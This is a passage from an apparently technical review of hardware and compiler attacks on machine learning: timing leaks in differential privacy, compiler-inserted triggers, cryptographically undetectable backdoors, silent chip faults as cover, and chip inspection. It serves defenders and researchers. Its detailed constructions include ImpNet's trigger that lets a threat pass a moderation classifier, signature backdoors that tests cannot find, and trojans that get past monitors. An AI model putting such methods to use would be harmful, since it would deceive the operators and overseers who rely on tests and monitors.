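The obvious defence is to make every noise draw take equally long. Padding each query to 41 microseconds slowed the credit example by 10.5 per cent. Software can also generate the noise in advance. *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Near-Linear Deterministic Time* (Kerschbaum, Lee and Wu, 2025) gives a method that needs a fixed number of basic operations for each noise value. Its analysis assumes that the chip performs each basic operation in constant time. But earlier researchers had found that some processors multiply by zero noticeably faster than by other numbers, and had used this to attack private programs.

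### What the definition leaves out

The timing attack doesn't contradict any theorem, because the usual definition of differential privacy does not count the running time as a result. Ratliff and Vadhan (2024), in *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks*, extend the guarantee to an attacker who also has a clock. One version of the stronger definition, set out in *Securing Unbounded Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2025), treats the result and the running time T as a pair:

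P[(M(D), T(D)) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[(M(D′), T(D′)) ∈ S] + δ.

A program's running time depends on the machine, so the privacy definition specifies the environment in which the program runs. A proof for one processor may not hold on another. Ratliff and Vadhan's method starts with a program whose running time changes only slightly when one person's data changes, then adds a random delay to hide that change. An attacker who knew the random seed for the delay could compute the delay and subtract it, as with any other noise.

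An attacker who can read the accelerator's memory can copy the training data and the gradients before DP-SGD adds noise, so they don't need to analyse the noise. Rowhammer attacks that take over a GPU's page tables give this kind of access on some cards. Nobody has reported using them against private training, but DP-SGD would not stop them.

Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, describe a leak caused by a step before training. Many developers first delete duplicate examples. An attacker can add several pictures that each count as a near-duplicate of one person's picture, but not of each other. If that person's picture is in the data, the filter removes the attacker's pictures as well. One person's data then changes many training examples, whereas the proof for DP-SGD allows for a change in only one. The attacker can tell whether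 the person's picture was in the data by testing whether the model learned the added pictures. The attack needs no hardware fault, and it works because the proof covers training but not the filtering before it.

None of these studies used malicious hardware. The table compares what researchers have shown with what a hardware attacker would have to do; the last column is inference.

| Weakness | Evidence so far | What a malicious chip could do |
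|---|---|---|
| Too little noise | Calculation only | Shrink the noise while adding it |
| Predictable noise | Clock-based seeds and fixed keys in ordinary software | Replace the physical source with a sequence its designer can calculate |
| Gaps between noise values | Experiments with standard libraries on sound processors | Use fewer random bits |
| Running time | Measurements of standard libraries on sound processors | Make an operation's speed depend on the data |
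| Readable memory | GPU takeovers on ordinary cards, though not during private training | Copy raw gradients to where the attacker can read them |

### Enforcing privacy inside the accelerator

Hardware can also help enforce the guarantee. In June, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) published a design for this, *DataGuard*. They consider hospitals in federated learning that have to run someone else's training program. The program needs access to patient records, and a hospital can't easily check that only properly noised gradients leave its machine.

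DataGuard lets the program calculate whatever it likes but controls what gets out:

1. The accelerator attaches a tag to every block of 512 bytes. Ordinary results get the tag 0, which marks them as sensitive.
2. A special instruction adds noise from a protected area of memory and tags the result with the number of the current round. It also keeps a running total of the squares of the original values.
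3. A second instruction uses that total to check that the gradient was no longer than the clipping threshold, and then moves the round counter on by one.
4. Trusted software on the hospital's computer releases only data that carries a valid tag, and only while the privacy budget lasts.

If each round uses an ε of 0.4 and the hospital sets a total privacy budget of 5, the program can release results from 12 rounds. A malicious program could apply the special instructions to raw patient records instead of gradients, but this would give no advantage, because the records would get the same length limit and noise.

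DataGuard's basic version clips the gradient of a whole batch to a length C, so the gradients from two different datasets can be up to 2C apart. With C set to 1, the sensitivity is 2, and the classical formula used in the proof gives a σ of 24.2 for an ε of 0.4. An extended version clips each example's gradient separately, as DP-SGD normally does, and also enforces the random choice of examples.

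In simulations of four accelerator designs, the basic version slowed training by an average of 0.09 to 0.20 per cent and the extended version by 0.31 to 0.55 per cent. Sanjaya and colleagues estimate that the changes would enlarge a chip by about 0.01 or 0.05 per cent, but they have not manufactured such a chip. The design doesn't suit GPUs, because their caches make the data too hard to track.

The trusted software generates the noise outside the accelerator, on the main processor. The prototype uses NumPy, whose generators are not cryptographically secure. Jin and colleagues attacked NumPy's Gaussian noise through its rounding. The proof treats the noise as ideal. Sanjaya and colleagues say that a better source, including a hardware one, could easily replace NumPy, and a real product would need one.

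DataGuard lets users run a training program they don't trust, but they must trust the accelerator, the main processor and the privileged software. That is sensible for a hospital that controls its own machines and worries about someone else's code. DataGuard does not protect against a tampered accelerator. A trojan in the accelerator could put a valid tag on raw gradients, and the trusted software would send them out.

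## Why testing outputs misses these attacks

A hospital that doubted its accelerator would probably begin by running inputs with known answers and checking the outputs. This is a black-box test, meaning that it doesn't examine the weights or the circuitry. Such tests find common faults quickly, but an attacker can choose a trigger so rare that no practical number of tests would set it off.

### How many tests a rare trigger needs

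Suppose a randomly chosen test input sets off the trigger with probability p. One test misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one test sets it off is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each test independently has probability p of triggering the attack, the chance that n tests trigger it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For this chance to reach 95 per cent, (1 − p)^n must fall to 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), so pn has to be about 3, and the tester needs about 3/p tests.

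| Trigger | Tests for a 95% chance | Time at 2,000 tests a second | Time at a billion tests a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 seconds | 3 microseconds |
| One input in a million | 3 million | 25 minutes | 3 milliseconds |
| A random 32-bit pattern | 1.3 × 10^10 | 75 days | 13 seconds |
| A random 64-bit pattern | 5.5 × 10^19 | 880 million years | 1,750 years |

By the same rule, a tester who sees no failures in a million tests can be 95 per cent confident only that p is below three in a million.

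The value of p depends on the test inputs as well as the trigger. If none of the test photographs shows a stop sign with a yellow Post-it on it, p is zero for that test set, however many photographs it contains. The attacker can put a Post-it on a stop sign themselves rather than wait for one to appear by chance.

The formula also overstates the chance of detection because it counts every trigger that goes off as detected. A classifier with 95 per cent accuracy gets about 500 of 10,000 test images wrong anyway, and one more error would not attract attention. To recognise the extra error, the tester would need to know the untampered network's output for that image.

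### Triggers that inputs cannot reach

If a payload activates only on or after a certain date, p is zero for every input until that date, so the formula gives zero for any n. Setting the clock forward helps only if the trojan reads a clock that the tester controls.

A tester can more easily trigger a run counter like FINN-Tro's, provided that the chip keeps running without a restart. The attacker can set the target higher than the number of runs in the owner's tests, but the chip must still reach it within its working life. At 2,000 runs a second, a chip would take about 17 years to count to 2^40, by which time its owner would probably have replaced it.

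A backdoor that depends on the type of GPU won't be triggered by a test on a machine with a different type. A test before delivery can't find bits that someone flips a month later. An attacker can also combine conditions, for example by requiring both a pattern in the input and 10 million earlier runs. A tester could then feed in the right pattern on the first day and see nothing wrong.

### A trigger that the compiler adds

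In *ImpNet* (2022), Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues altered TVM, a widely used compiler for neural networks, so that it adds a trigger detector to the network it compiles. When the detector finds the trigger, the compiled program gives the attacker's answer. The attack doesn't change the owner's training data, weights or network structure.

In text, the trigger is the spacing between repetitions of a common word. In one demonstration, a model that flags harmful messages passed a threat to blow up buses and train stations as harmless when the word "and" appeared at the right intervals. If the word appears seven times, with gaps of up to nine tokens (words or parts of words), there are 9^7, or about 4.8 million, possible patterns. The chosen pattern appears nowhere in Wikipedia, so testing on ordinary text would almost certainly miss it. But a defender who knew the format could try every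 pattern in about 40 minutes at 2,000 tests a second.

The image trigger has far too many possible patterns for such a search. It shifts colour values by one step in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, a change too small for a person to see. Each pixel has three colour values, and the attacker chooses whether to shift each of the patch's 300 values, so there are 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. Both triggers worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall.

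Clifford and colleagues also examined an infected program with a tool that turns machine code back into readable code. The backdoor added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function. Three new functions had revealing names, but a supplier of precompiled models could remove the names. The researchers consider the backdoor practically impossible to find this way unless the inspector already knows how the attack works.

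None of these models had a certificate. A certificate for the owner's network would not cover the detector, because the compiler adds it afterwards.

### A trigger protected by a digital signature

A secret pattern is exposed once someone sees a triggered input or reads the detector. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a trigger without this weakness. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to sell applicants a small change to their details that guarantees approval, but the bank will test the classifier before using it.

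Their warm-up version uses a checksum. It divides the input's values into n groups and checks whether the number of non-negative values in each group is odd or even. The backdoor opens only if all n results match a secret list. If the list is chosen at random, the probability that a given input matches it is 2^(−n). The attacker can make any input match by changing the sign of one value in each group that fails. A small colour photograph has 3,072 values, so 64 groups would have 48 values each, and the attacker would have to change about 32 values on average. The arithmetic in the table shows that this is enough to defeat output tests, but someone who reads the network can copy the secret list.

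The full version replaces the checksum with a digital signature, the method that software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. The attacker has a private key, which produces signatures, and a matching public key, which can only check them. The backdoored classifier f* treats each input as three parts: a message w, a bit y and a space s for a signature. If f is the honest classifier, then

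f*(w, y, s) = the answer that y selects, if s is a valid signature on (w, y);
f*(w, y, s) = f(w, y, s), otherwise.

To get a loan approved, the attacker sets y to "approve", signs (w, y) with the private key and writes the signature into s. The attacker changes only y and s, which can be stored in details nobody looks at, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

The proof that testing can't find this backdoor works by contradiction. Suppose someone has an efficient method for finding an input on which f* and f differ. A forger who has only the public key could then:

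1. build f*, which contains the public key but not the private one;
2. run the method on f*;
3. use the public key to check every input that the method tries, and keep any that contains a valid signature.

The original classifier f and the backdoored classifier f* differ only on inputs with a valid signature. To find an input where they differ, a tester would have to produce a valid signature without the private key, which a secure signature scheme makes infeasible. The same reasoning applies to a test that only tries to tell whether a backdoor exists, because f* gives exactly the same answers as f until the tester submits a valid signature.

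The result assumes that secure signature schemes exist. They do if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers generally believe that such functions exist but have not proved it. The tester must also have limited computing power, since someone with unlimited time could try every possible signature. The input must have room for a signature, and the attacker must keep the private key secret.

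Goldwasser and colleagues also prove the stronger result that reading the code of f* does not help anyone find an input that triggers the backdoor, and that collecting inputs the attacker has already signed does not help anyone find new ones. An auditor who found the signature check would know that the classifier had a backdoor but could not use the backdoor to cause a wrong answer.

### Backdoors that survive inspection of the weights

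A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test of inputs and outputs can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. It is white-box undetectable if this holds even for a tester who has the complete model, including every weight. The signature backdoor meets only the black-box standard, because a tester who has the model can see the code that checks signatures.

Goldwasser and colleagues achieved the white-box standard for networks with one hidden layer of random weights, in which only the output layer is trained. The attacker draws the random weights from a distribution that looks normal but contains a hidden direction. Adding a secret vector to any input reverses the sign of every hidden neuron's output, which reverses the answer. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers, so the correct program can run on the correct data and still produce a backdoored network.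 A corrupted hardware random number generator could in principle plant this backdoor, but the work is purely theoretical. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to find the secret vector.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) removed both restrictions for companies that obfuscate their models. Obfuscation rewrites a program to make its code extremely hard to understand without changing how it behaves. A company might do this legitimately to protect its trade secrets. The proof requires a very strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which is still too slow for real networks.

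*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack on ordinary image classifiers. The attack adds a faint signal along a secret direction to some of the weights in the final layers, then covers it with random noise. Finding the signal is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a few unusually variable coordinates in noisy data.

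| Construction | Hidden from | Assumption | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Tests of outputs | One-way functions exist | Any classifier |
| Random weights (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Inspection of the weights | Certain lattice problems, or sparse PCA, are hard | One hidden layer of random weights |
| Obfuscation (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Inspection of the whole model | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Any network that its maker obfuscates |
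| Signal under noise (Choudhary and colleagues) | Inspection of the weights | Sparse PCA is hard | Image classifiers with fully connected final layers |

Of the four attacks, only the one by Choudhary and colleagues comes with experiments on ordinary trained networks. The trigger worked on 61 to 99.6 per cent of images, depending on the network and the image collection. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But accuracy on ordinary images fell by up to 9 percentage points.

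That loss matters because the proof compares the backdoored network with a clean one with only the noise added. In the experiments, the noise alone lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. On some networks, a simple accuracy test would therefore separate the two quite well, although the theorem is supposed to cover every efficient test. The theorem describes the limit as layers become ever wider and gives no rate of convergence, so it may guarantee little for networks of ordinary size. The attack is more convincing on vision transformers, where accuracy fell by less than 1.5 points.

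### Moving the check into the chip

An attacker who controls the chip doesn't need any of the white-box constructions. The model file can contain the unmodified network f, while a circuit adds the signature check that turns it into f*. The owner can read every weight but still has only black-box access to the machine. The attacker can use any network and needs only the weakest assumption in the table.

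A circuit that checks signatures would be much larger than HAMLOCK's, which reads one to three values. None of the accelerator trojans described so far contains such a circuit. A comparator for a fixed 64-bit pattern would be small and would also defeat output tests, but an inspector who found it could read the pattern and use it to demonstrate the wrong answers.

Goldwasser and colleagues call undetectable backdoors a significant obstacle to certifying robustness, because a backdoored classifier can look exactly like a robust one while every input has a harmful neighbour. The obstacle is that good networks go without certificates. A sound verifier won't issue false certificates, so it must refuse to certify a backdoored network for any radius that includes the harmful neighbour. If it can't tell that network's weights from honest ones, it must nearly always refuse to certify the honest network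 too.

When the check is in the chip, the verifier certifies the honest file, but the certificate is false for the deployed model. Suppose the attacker writes a 512-bit signature, a common length, and the bit y into the lowest bits of 513 colour values in a small photograph. On a scale from 0 to 1, each value changes by at most 1/255, so the image moves by at most √513/255, or about 0.09. A certificate with a radius of 0.25 covers the altered image, but the chip gives it whatever class the attacker selected. This is a calculation, and nobody has demonstrated the attack on a certified system.

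Randomised smoothing would stop this particular trigger, because noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 typically moves each colour value by dozens of steps and destroys the signature before the chip can read it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that smoothing can neutralise a backdoor in any classifier without detecting it, as long as the attacker's changes are much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level could use larger changes or build error correction into the trigger. The protection also disappears if the accelerator adds the noise, because a trojan could read the clean image first.

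### Rounding differences as cover

A tester who finds a wrong answer still has to recognise it as tampering. Even chips that haven't been tampered with can round numbers differently, so anyone comparing two devices has to accept some difference in their outputs.

The size of rounding errors depends on the number format. In bfloat16, a single rounding can change a number by up to about 0.4 per cent, and the errors build up over a long calculation. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that rounding in such formats can exceed the limits that standard error checks allow. A strict limit therefore produces many false alarms, but loosening it lets real corruption through. A payload that stays within the loose limit can change a model's decision only when the top options have nearly equal scores, but an attacker who also supplies the model can arrange for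 this to happen.

### Faulty chips as cover

Some chips produce wrong results by accident without reporting an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and large computing companies now treat it as routine. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues measured it across Google's data centres (*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, 2025). Meta (2025) published an estimate for its own hardware, Lei and colleagues monitored training at ByteDance, and *LLM-PRISM* (2026) collects figures from two well-known training runs.

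| Where | Source | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 11 computing platforms | Mitra and colleagues | About 1,000 chips per million cause silent corruption (318 to 1,857, depending on the platform) |
| Meta | Meta | About one fault per thousand devices, against one per million for older kinds of bit flip |
| Training of Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs | *LLM-PRISM* | Six interruptions in 54 days |
| Training of Gemini | *LLM-PRISM* | One event every week or two |
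| ByteDance, language-model training | Lei and colleagues | 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours |

The figures count different things but agree fairly well. ByteDance's rate is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. At Google's rate, the owner of 10,000 chips should expect about ten to silently corrupt data, so one more with a trojan would not stand out.

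A defective chip is wrong only occasionally. Mitra and colleagues found that known defective machine-learning accelerators produced a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days. The wrong outputs also tend to look normal. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*. Only 1.01 per cent of the silent corruptions were infinities or the special value "not a number", which software can easily catch, and the rest were ordinary but incorrect numbers.

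Factory and acceptance tests miss many of these chips. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance in *SDCs in the Wild* and report that synthetic stress tests miss more than 60 per cent of such devices. Lei and colleagues, who also worked with ByteDance, say that standard diagnostic tools find about 70 per cent. Nobody designed these chips to pass the tests, yet even by the second estimate the tools miss about 30 per cent of them.

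Testing can miss hardware faults partly because some occur so rarely. When Zheng and colleagues reran the exact workload that had exposed each faulty GPU, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. By the formula for rare triggers, a tester would need about 300 million attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the rarest fault. Some faults also depend on the data. Lei and colleagues traced one to a matrix multiplication that went wrong only when the numbers fell within certain ranges, much as a trojan responds only to certain inputs.

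The timing of faults doesn't reliably distinguish ordinary defects from trojans either. A quarter of the faults that Zheng and colleagues tracked appeared before deployment, while 40 per cent appeared after about a year. They blame gradual wear, whereas Mitra and colleagues blame manufacturing defects, some of which take time to show. In either case, a chip that works for a year and then starts making mistakes could have an ordinary defect or a trojan with a long delay.

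### Telling sabotage from malfunction

Engineers usually suspect the software first. Zheng and colleagues describe ten training runs that started from the same saved model on the same machines. In six of them, the training error suddenly jumped, at different steps, while the other four ran smoothly. A defective GPU caused the jumps, but they looked like the result of a software bug or unstable training, which engineers often spend days or weeks ruling out.

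Operators who identify a bad chip rarely find out what is wrong with it. Google sends fewer than 10 per cent of its defective chips back to the vendor for detailed analysis, according to Mitra and colleagues, because replacing them is cheaper. The vendor could not reproduce the problem in 36 per cent of the chips Google did send. Some of those chips were probably sound, and another part of the machine had failed. An operator would probably also remove a chip with a trojan without learning what was wrong with it. That would stop the attack on that machine, but nobody would know there had been one.

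The table below lists several differences an investigator could look for. The left column draws mainly on the ByteDance studies, and the right column is inference from how trojans work.

| | Accidental defect | Trojan with a trigger in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the same input | Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | Wrong every time |
| Other chips of the same design | Usually right | Also wrong, if they all contain the trojan |
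| The wrong answers | Irregular | The ones the attacker chose |

The investigator needs the triggering input to make any of these comparisons, but may not know which of millions of inputs it was. A trojan's designer could also imitate a defect, for instance by making the payload act only some of the time.

Monitoring for accidental faults can even help hide a trojan. The system Lei and colleagues built flags suspicious results during training, repeats the calculations and compares the bits. A defective chip will usually give a different result the second time. But a trojan that responds to the input would give the same wrong result if the repeat ran on the same chip, and the system would attribute the alarm to rounding.

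### Tests that can still work

Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that efficient tests can't detect particular backdoors in classifiers if they see only the outputs or, for some networks, the weights as well. Their conclusion that detecting backdoors is impossible goes further than these theorems, which don't cover tests that use a microscope, a power meter, a trusted copy of the original model or the time the chip takes to answer.

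Output tests also remain useful against careless attackers. A payload that acts on every fifth run will act within five runs. With 10,000 test images and a normal accuracy of 95 per cent, the number of errors varies by about 22 by chance, so a payload that caused 100 extra errors would be obvious. Running these tests forces the attacker to use a rarer trigger or a smaller payload.

Rarer triggers are harder to deliver. An attacker who uploads a file can set every bit of an image, but someone who puts a sticker on a road sign has to allow for distance, lighting and camera noise. A trigger that works under those conditions must match many slightly different images, which makes it easier to find by accident. Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that image compression or a little added noise could disable their image trigger. They suggest running each input twice, once with noise, and treating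 completely different answers as a sign of a backdoor. This doubles the computation and could miss a trigger that still works with the noise added.

Testers don't have to guess the trigger if they compare the chip's outputs with those of a trusted second device while both handle real inputs, because the attacker has to supply the trigger. This comparison exposes even a signature backdoor the first time someone uses it, as long as the payload changes the answer by more than the permitted rounding difference. The permitted difference can be zero if both devices add numbers in the same order. Zheng and colleagues found that making training repeatable bit for bit changed the time per step by less than 0.01 per cent.

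The second device must not contain the same trojan, so another chip from the same production run may be a poor choice. Comparing answers also can't reveal a payload that leaks secrets without changing the answers, or show that an attacker can predict the noise used in private training.

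## Inspecting chips for hidden changes

Even a payload that leaks secrets without changing any answers needs wires and transistors, so an inspector can look for the circuit instead of waiting for it to act. Each kind of inspection compares the chip or its design with a reference the inspector trusts, and misses any tampering that is also in the reference.

| Method | What the inspector trusts | What it can find | Main cost | What it misses |
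|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal checking of the design | A written specification | Forbidden behaviour or connections, even behind a rare trigger | Experts' time to write the rules | Anything the rules allow, and every later change |
| Tests aimed at rare internal states | The design, or a simulation of it | Triggers built from a few rarely used signals | Low, and the chip survives | Extremely rare triggers and long delays |
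| Power and timing measurements | A chip known to be clean | Large added circuits, or a payload in action | Low, once there is a trusted chip | Effects smaller than the differences between clean chips |
| Imaging of the silicon | The layout file | Added, missing or swapped cells, whatever their trigger | Special equipment, long hours and the chip itself | Changes that look the same, and tampering already in the layout |

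### Checking the design before manufacture

A proof about the complete design can expose a trojan without setting it off. In *Hardware Trojan Design and Detection with Formal Verification to Deep Neural Network*, Chen, Huang and colleagues tried a quicker version of such a proof on the design of a chip that reads handwritten digits. They added five trojans, each of which activates a set number of clock cycles after a particular sequence of inputs. Four replace image data or weights on their way to the multiplication circuit, and the most damaging cuts accuracy from 99.64 to 6.32 per cent. The fifth sends the secret weights out of the chip and leaves accuracy unchanged. Seven days of simulation with random images did not set off the trigger.

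The researchers then used a model checker, a program that explores every state a circuit can reach. They gave it two rules: data entering the multiplication circuit must come from the memory, and weights must not reach the chip's output without passing through that circuit. The checker found all five trojans in an average of 0.3 seconds. Because it checked for connections that should not exist, it didn't have to find the trigger by chance.

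But the researchers wrote the rules by hand and already knew what their trojans did. A payload that changes a score at the end of the calculation, as HAMLOCK's does, breaks neither rule. Catching it would depend on further rules for the arithmetic, which the researchers also wrote for each module. Their classifier had no robustness certificate, and none of the other inspection studies described here involved a certified or privately trained model.

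When a full proof is impractical, engineers can focus their tests on signals that rarely change, because a trojan's designer often combines several of these into a trigger. Suppose a trigger needs four wires to carry a 1 at once, and random inputs put a 1 on each wire once in 1,000 tests. If the wires are independent, random inputs would set off the trigger once in 10^12 tests. Inputs chosen to put a 1 on each wire once in ten tests would set it off once in 10,000 tests. *ATTRITION* (2022) cites a test generator that uses reinforcement learning, and others that choose inputs to make a trojan's effect on power use easier to measure.

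Attackers can use the same analysis to choose the rarest signals. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using functional tests and power measurements routinely because they are cheap and leave the chip intact, but not as a replacement for physical inspection.

### Detectors that learn from examples

A machine-learning detector learns from examples of clean and infected designs, so nobody has to write detection rules. *TrojanLoC* (2025) uses language models with extra training on chip-design code to recognise infected modules, and reports F1 scores of 0.98 to 0.99. (F1 combines the share of trojans found with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.) Simply prompting GPT-4o gave an F1 score of 0.96.

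Such scores are useful to a defender only if they hold for trojans unlike those in the training data. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) tested this on graph neural networks, which treat a circuit as a set of connected gates. Detectors trained on small public designs could not reliably find unfamiliar trojans in designs the size of a complete commercial chip. More training data may not be enough, because the shortcuts that let a detector handle such a large circuit also break up the paths it needs to follow. The inserted trojans also passed the usual checks that two versions of a design are equivalent.

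*TROJAN-GUARD* (2025) likewise criticises earlier detection studies for covering too few kinds of design. In *TrojanGYM* (2026), language models revise a trojan in response to a detector. One trained graph network could not catch all the types of trojan, so the project runs several and counts a design as infected if any of them raises an alarm. This catches more trojans, but it also accumulates the false alarms from every network.

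Language models have made new test cases much easier to produce. In *CITADEL*, Thangellamudi, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to write 15 trojans for five designs, including an encryption circuit and a small processor but no neural-network accelerator. All 15 worked when the researchers supplied the trigger, and none activated in runs of up to 100,000 random tests. This shows only that each trigger probably occurs in fewer than about 3 in 100,000 random tests. A finished chip could run 100,000 tests in under a minute, even at 2,000 a second. The researchers write that their trojans consistently evade existing detectors, but they report no results from any detector.

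The two projects also had different experiences with GPT-5. *TrojanGYM* used the older GPT-4 on the grounds that GPT-5 would refuse to write a trojan, so such refusals evidently can't be relied on to prevent trojans from being written.

### Comparing power and timing

Verifying a design does not protect against a foundry that later alters the layout. Measurements of the finished chip can in principle reveal such a change, because extra transistors draw current and an extra connection slightly slows a wire. A dormant trojan may leave a faint trace, while an active one changes power use much more, according to *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026).

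To recognise the trace, a tester needs measurements from a chip known to be clean. Becker (2013) raises the problem of how to get such a chip. If all the chips come from the same foundry, all of them may contain the trojan.

In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) showed how small a trojan can be. Their circuit moves a little charge into a capacitor each time a chosen wire switches, and the charge then leaks away. Ordinary programs switch the wire too seldom to fill the capacitor. An attacker's program switches it rapidly until the capacitor fills, and the circuit then changes the bit that decides whether a program has full control of the processor. A digital counter for the same job took 91 cells, but the analogue version can use just one. Checks on the design miss the trojan because a foundry can add it after the design is finished, and digital simulation does not model the charge.

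The researchers had the processor manufactured and tested ten chips. The attack worked on all ten, at temperatures from −25 to 100 °C, and none of the five ordinary programs they ran set it off. In simulations, one version of the trigger used 0.5 microwatts and another used 0.0053, both less than the chip's measured power variation of up to 3 microwatts either way. The trigger delayed the wire by 1.2 picoseconds, which is 0.03 per cent of a clock cycle.

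Averaging repeated measurements removes random noise from the readings of one chip, but it doesn't remove the differences between clean chips, which arise because no manufacturing process is perfectly even. Suppose clean chips use 20 milliwatts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and a trojan adds 0.0005 milliwatts, as the larger A2 trigger does. The trojan's effect is 800 times smaller than the standard deviation. For the averages of clean and infected chips to differ by three standard errors, a tester would need to measure about 11.5 million of each.

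*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) uses statistical analysis of electromagnetic measurements from the suspect chip, so it doesn't need a clean chip for comparison. It is designed for triggered trojans, so the payload must act during measurement. Designers can also build sensors into the chip. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) warns that an attacker may design a trojan to avoid these sensors or falsify their readings, and that normal ageing makes the readings harder to interpret.

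Work on neural-network chips has begun. Ahmed and colleagues cite a detector that applies machine learning to the power use of AI accelerators. Measuring total power is unlikely to be enough to detect hidden changes in large accelerators, since HAMLOCK's circuit would add as little as 0.01 per cent to it.

### Comparing the silicon with its layout

Imaging a chip can reveal a trojan that has never drawn a measurable amount of extra power. The best-known public test is the 2023 study *Red Team vs. Blue Team* by Endres Puschner and colleagues, described in Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. One of the researchers, Thorben Moos, had earlier designed chips and had them made in four manufacturing generations, called 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres from oldest to newest. The team could not alter the finished chips, so Moos made 40 small changes to the design files instead.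 The chips then differed from the files just as they would if a factory had tampered with them.

The researchers looking for the differences did not know what had been changed or where. They prepared the chips with chemical and mechanical methods, took several thousand electron-microscope images of the lowest layers and lined these up with the layouts. Software then compared each standard cell with the one in the layout. It found 37 of the 40 changes. It also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or roughly one per 3,000. At that rate, an accelerator with a billion cells would produce about 330,000 false alarms for people to check.

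All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a single speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. Puschner and colleagues suggested poor images and the larger variety of cells as causes. To separate the two, Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the images with a new method. The method compares the positions of vias, small vertical connections that show up as bright dots, with their average positions in up to 50 cells of the same type. The table covers the 24 changes that swapped one standard cell for another.

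| Generation | Swaps found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Swaps found by the new method | False alarms from the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

Better analysis of the same images therefore found the swaps that the original team had missed. But the original results were already public, so this was not a blind test. Dorschel and colleagues write that their method reduces false alarms on three of the four chips, whereas their figures show a reduction on only two. The processing takes little effort compared with the imaging. For the 28-nanometre chip, it took about a day on a laptop, plus two to four hours of checking by hand.

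### Changes that images do not show

An attacker who knew about this kind of inspection would swap cells that look alike. In the 28-nanometre library, Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells with opposite functions and identical via patterns. For example, one cell might pass a bit on unchanged while the other reverses it. The 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one such pair each, and the 65-nanometre library had none, although some of its pairs came close. A better microscope would help only partly, because the cells are built almost alike.

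Dorschel and colleagues designed, but did not manufacture, a trojan that gives every program full control of a small processor. It needed two swaps at 28 nanometres and three at 65, and no new wiring. Swaps like these are always active, so the right test can expose them. For example, swapping a cell on the wire that carries the sign of the small classifier's score would turn every 12 into −12, and the first test would fail. Hiding the change behind a rare trigger requires altering many more cells.

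Designers can remove most of this opportunity by not using the look-alike cells. Banning the nine look-alike cell types made the 28-nanometre processor only 0.013 per cent larger. An attacker could still insert a banned cell, but it would no longer resemble the cell that belongs there. Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alikes to become more common in newer chip generations, but their evidence comes from one 28-nanometre library, and leading AI accelerators are several generations newer.

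A foundry can also change how a transistor behaves without changing its shape, by altering its doping (the small amounts of other elements added to the silicon). Becker and colleagues altered only the doping in two designs, one of them part of a random number generator based on Intel's, so all the wiring still looked correct. A change like this in a real generator could make the noise in private training predictable.

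Becker's team believed that such changes would escape optical inspection. *Reversing stealthy dopant-level circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2015) then showed that an electron microscope can distinguish all the relevant types of doping. The inspector has to photograph a deeper layer, which takes up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer. The A2 researchers point out that these trojans can only modify existing circuits, so it is hard to give them an elaborate trigger, and ordinary tests are more likely to reveal them.

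The same researchers thought visual inspection had little chance of finding their own trojan, because its single gate looks like all the others. Automated comparison with the layout might do better, since the gate sits in a space that the layout leaves empty.

Warnecke et al. and Ahmed et al. both ran their trojans on real accelerators, using FPGAs. In an FPGA trojan like theirs, the malicious circuit is in the configuration and the silicon is normal, so imaging the chip would not have found it.

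### Certifying a whole shipment

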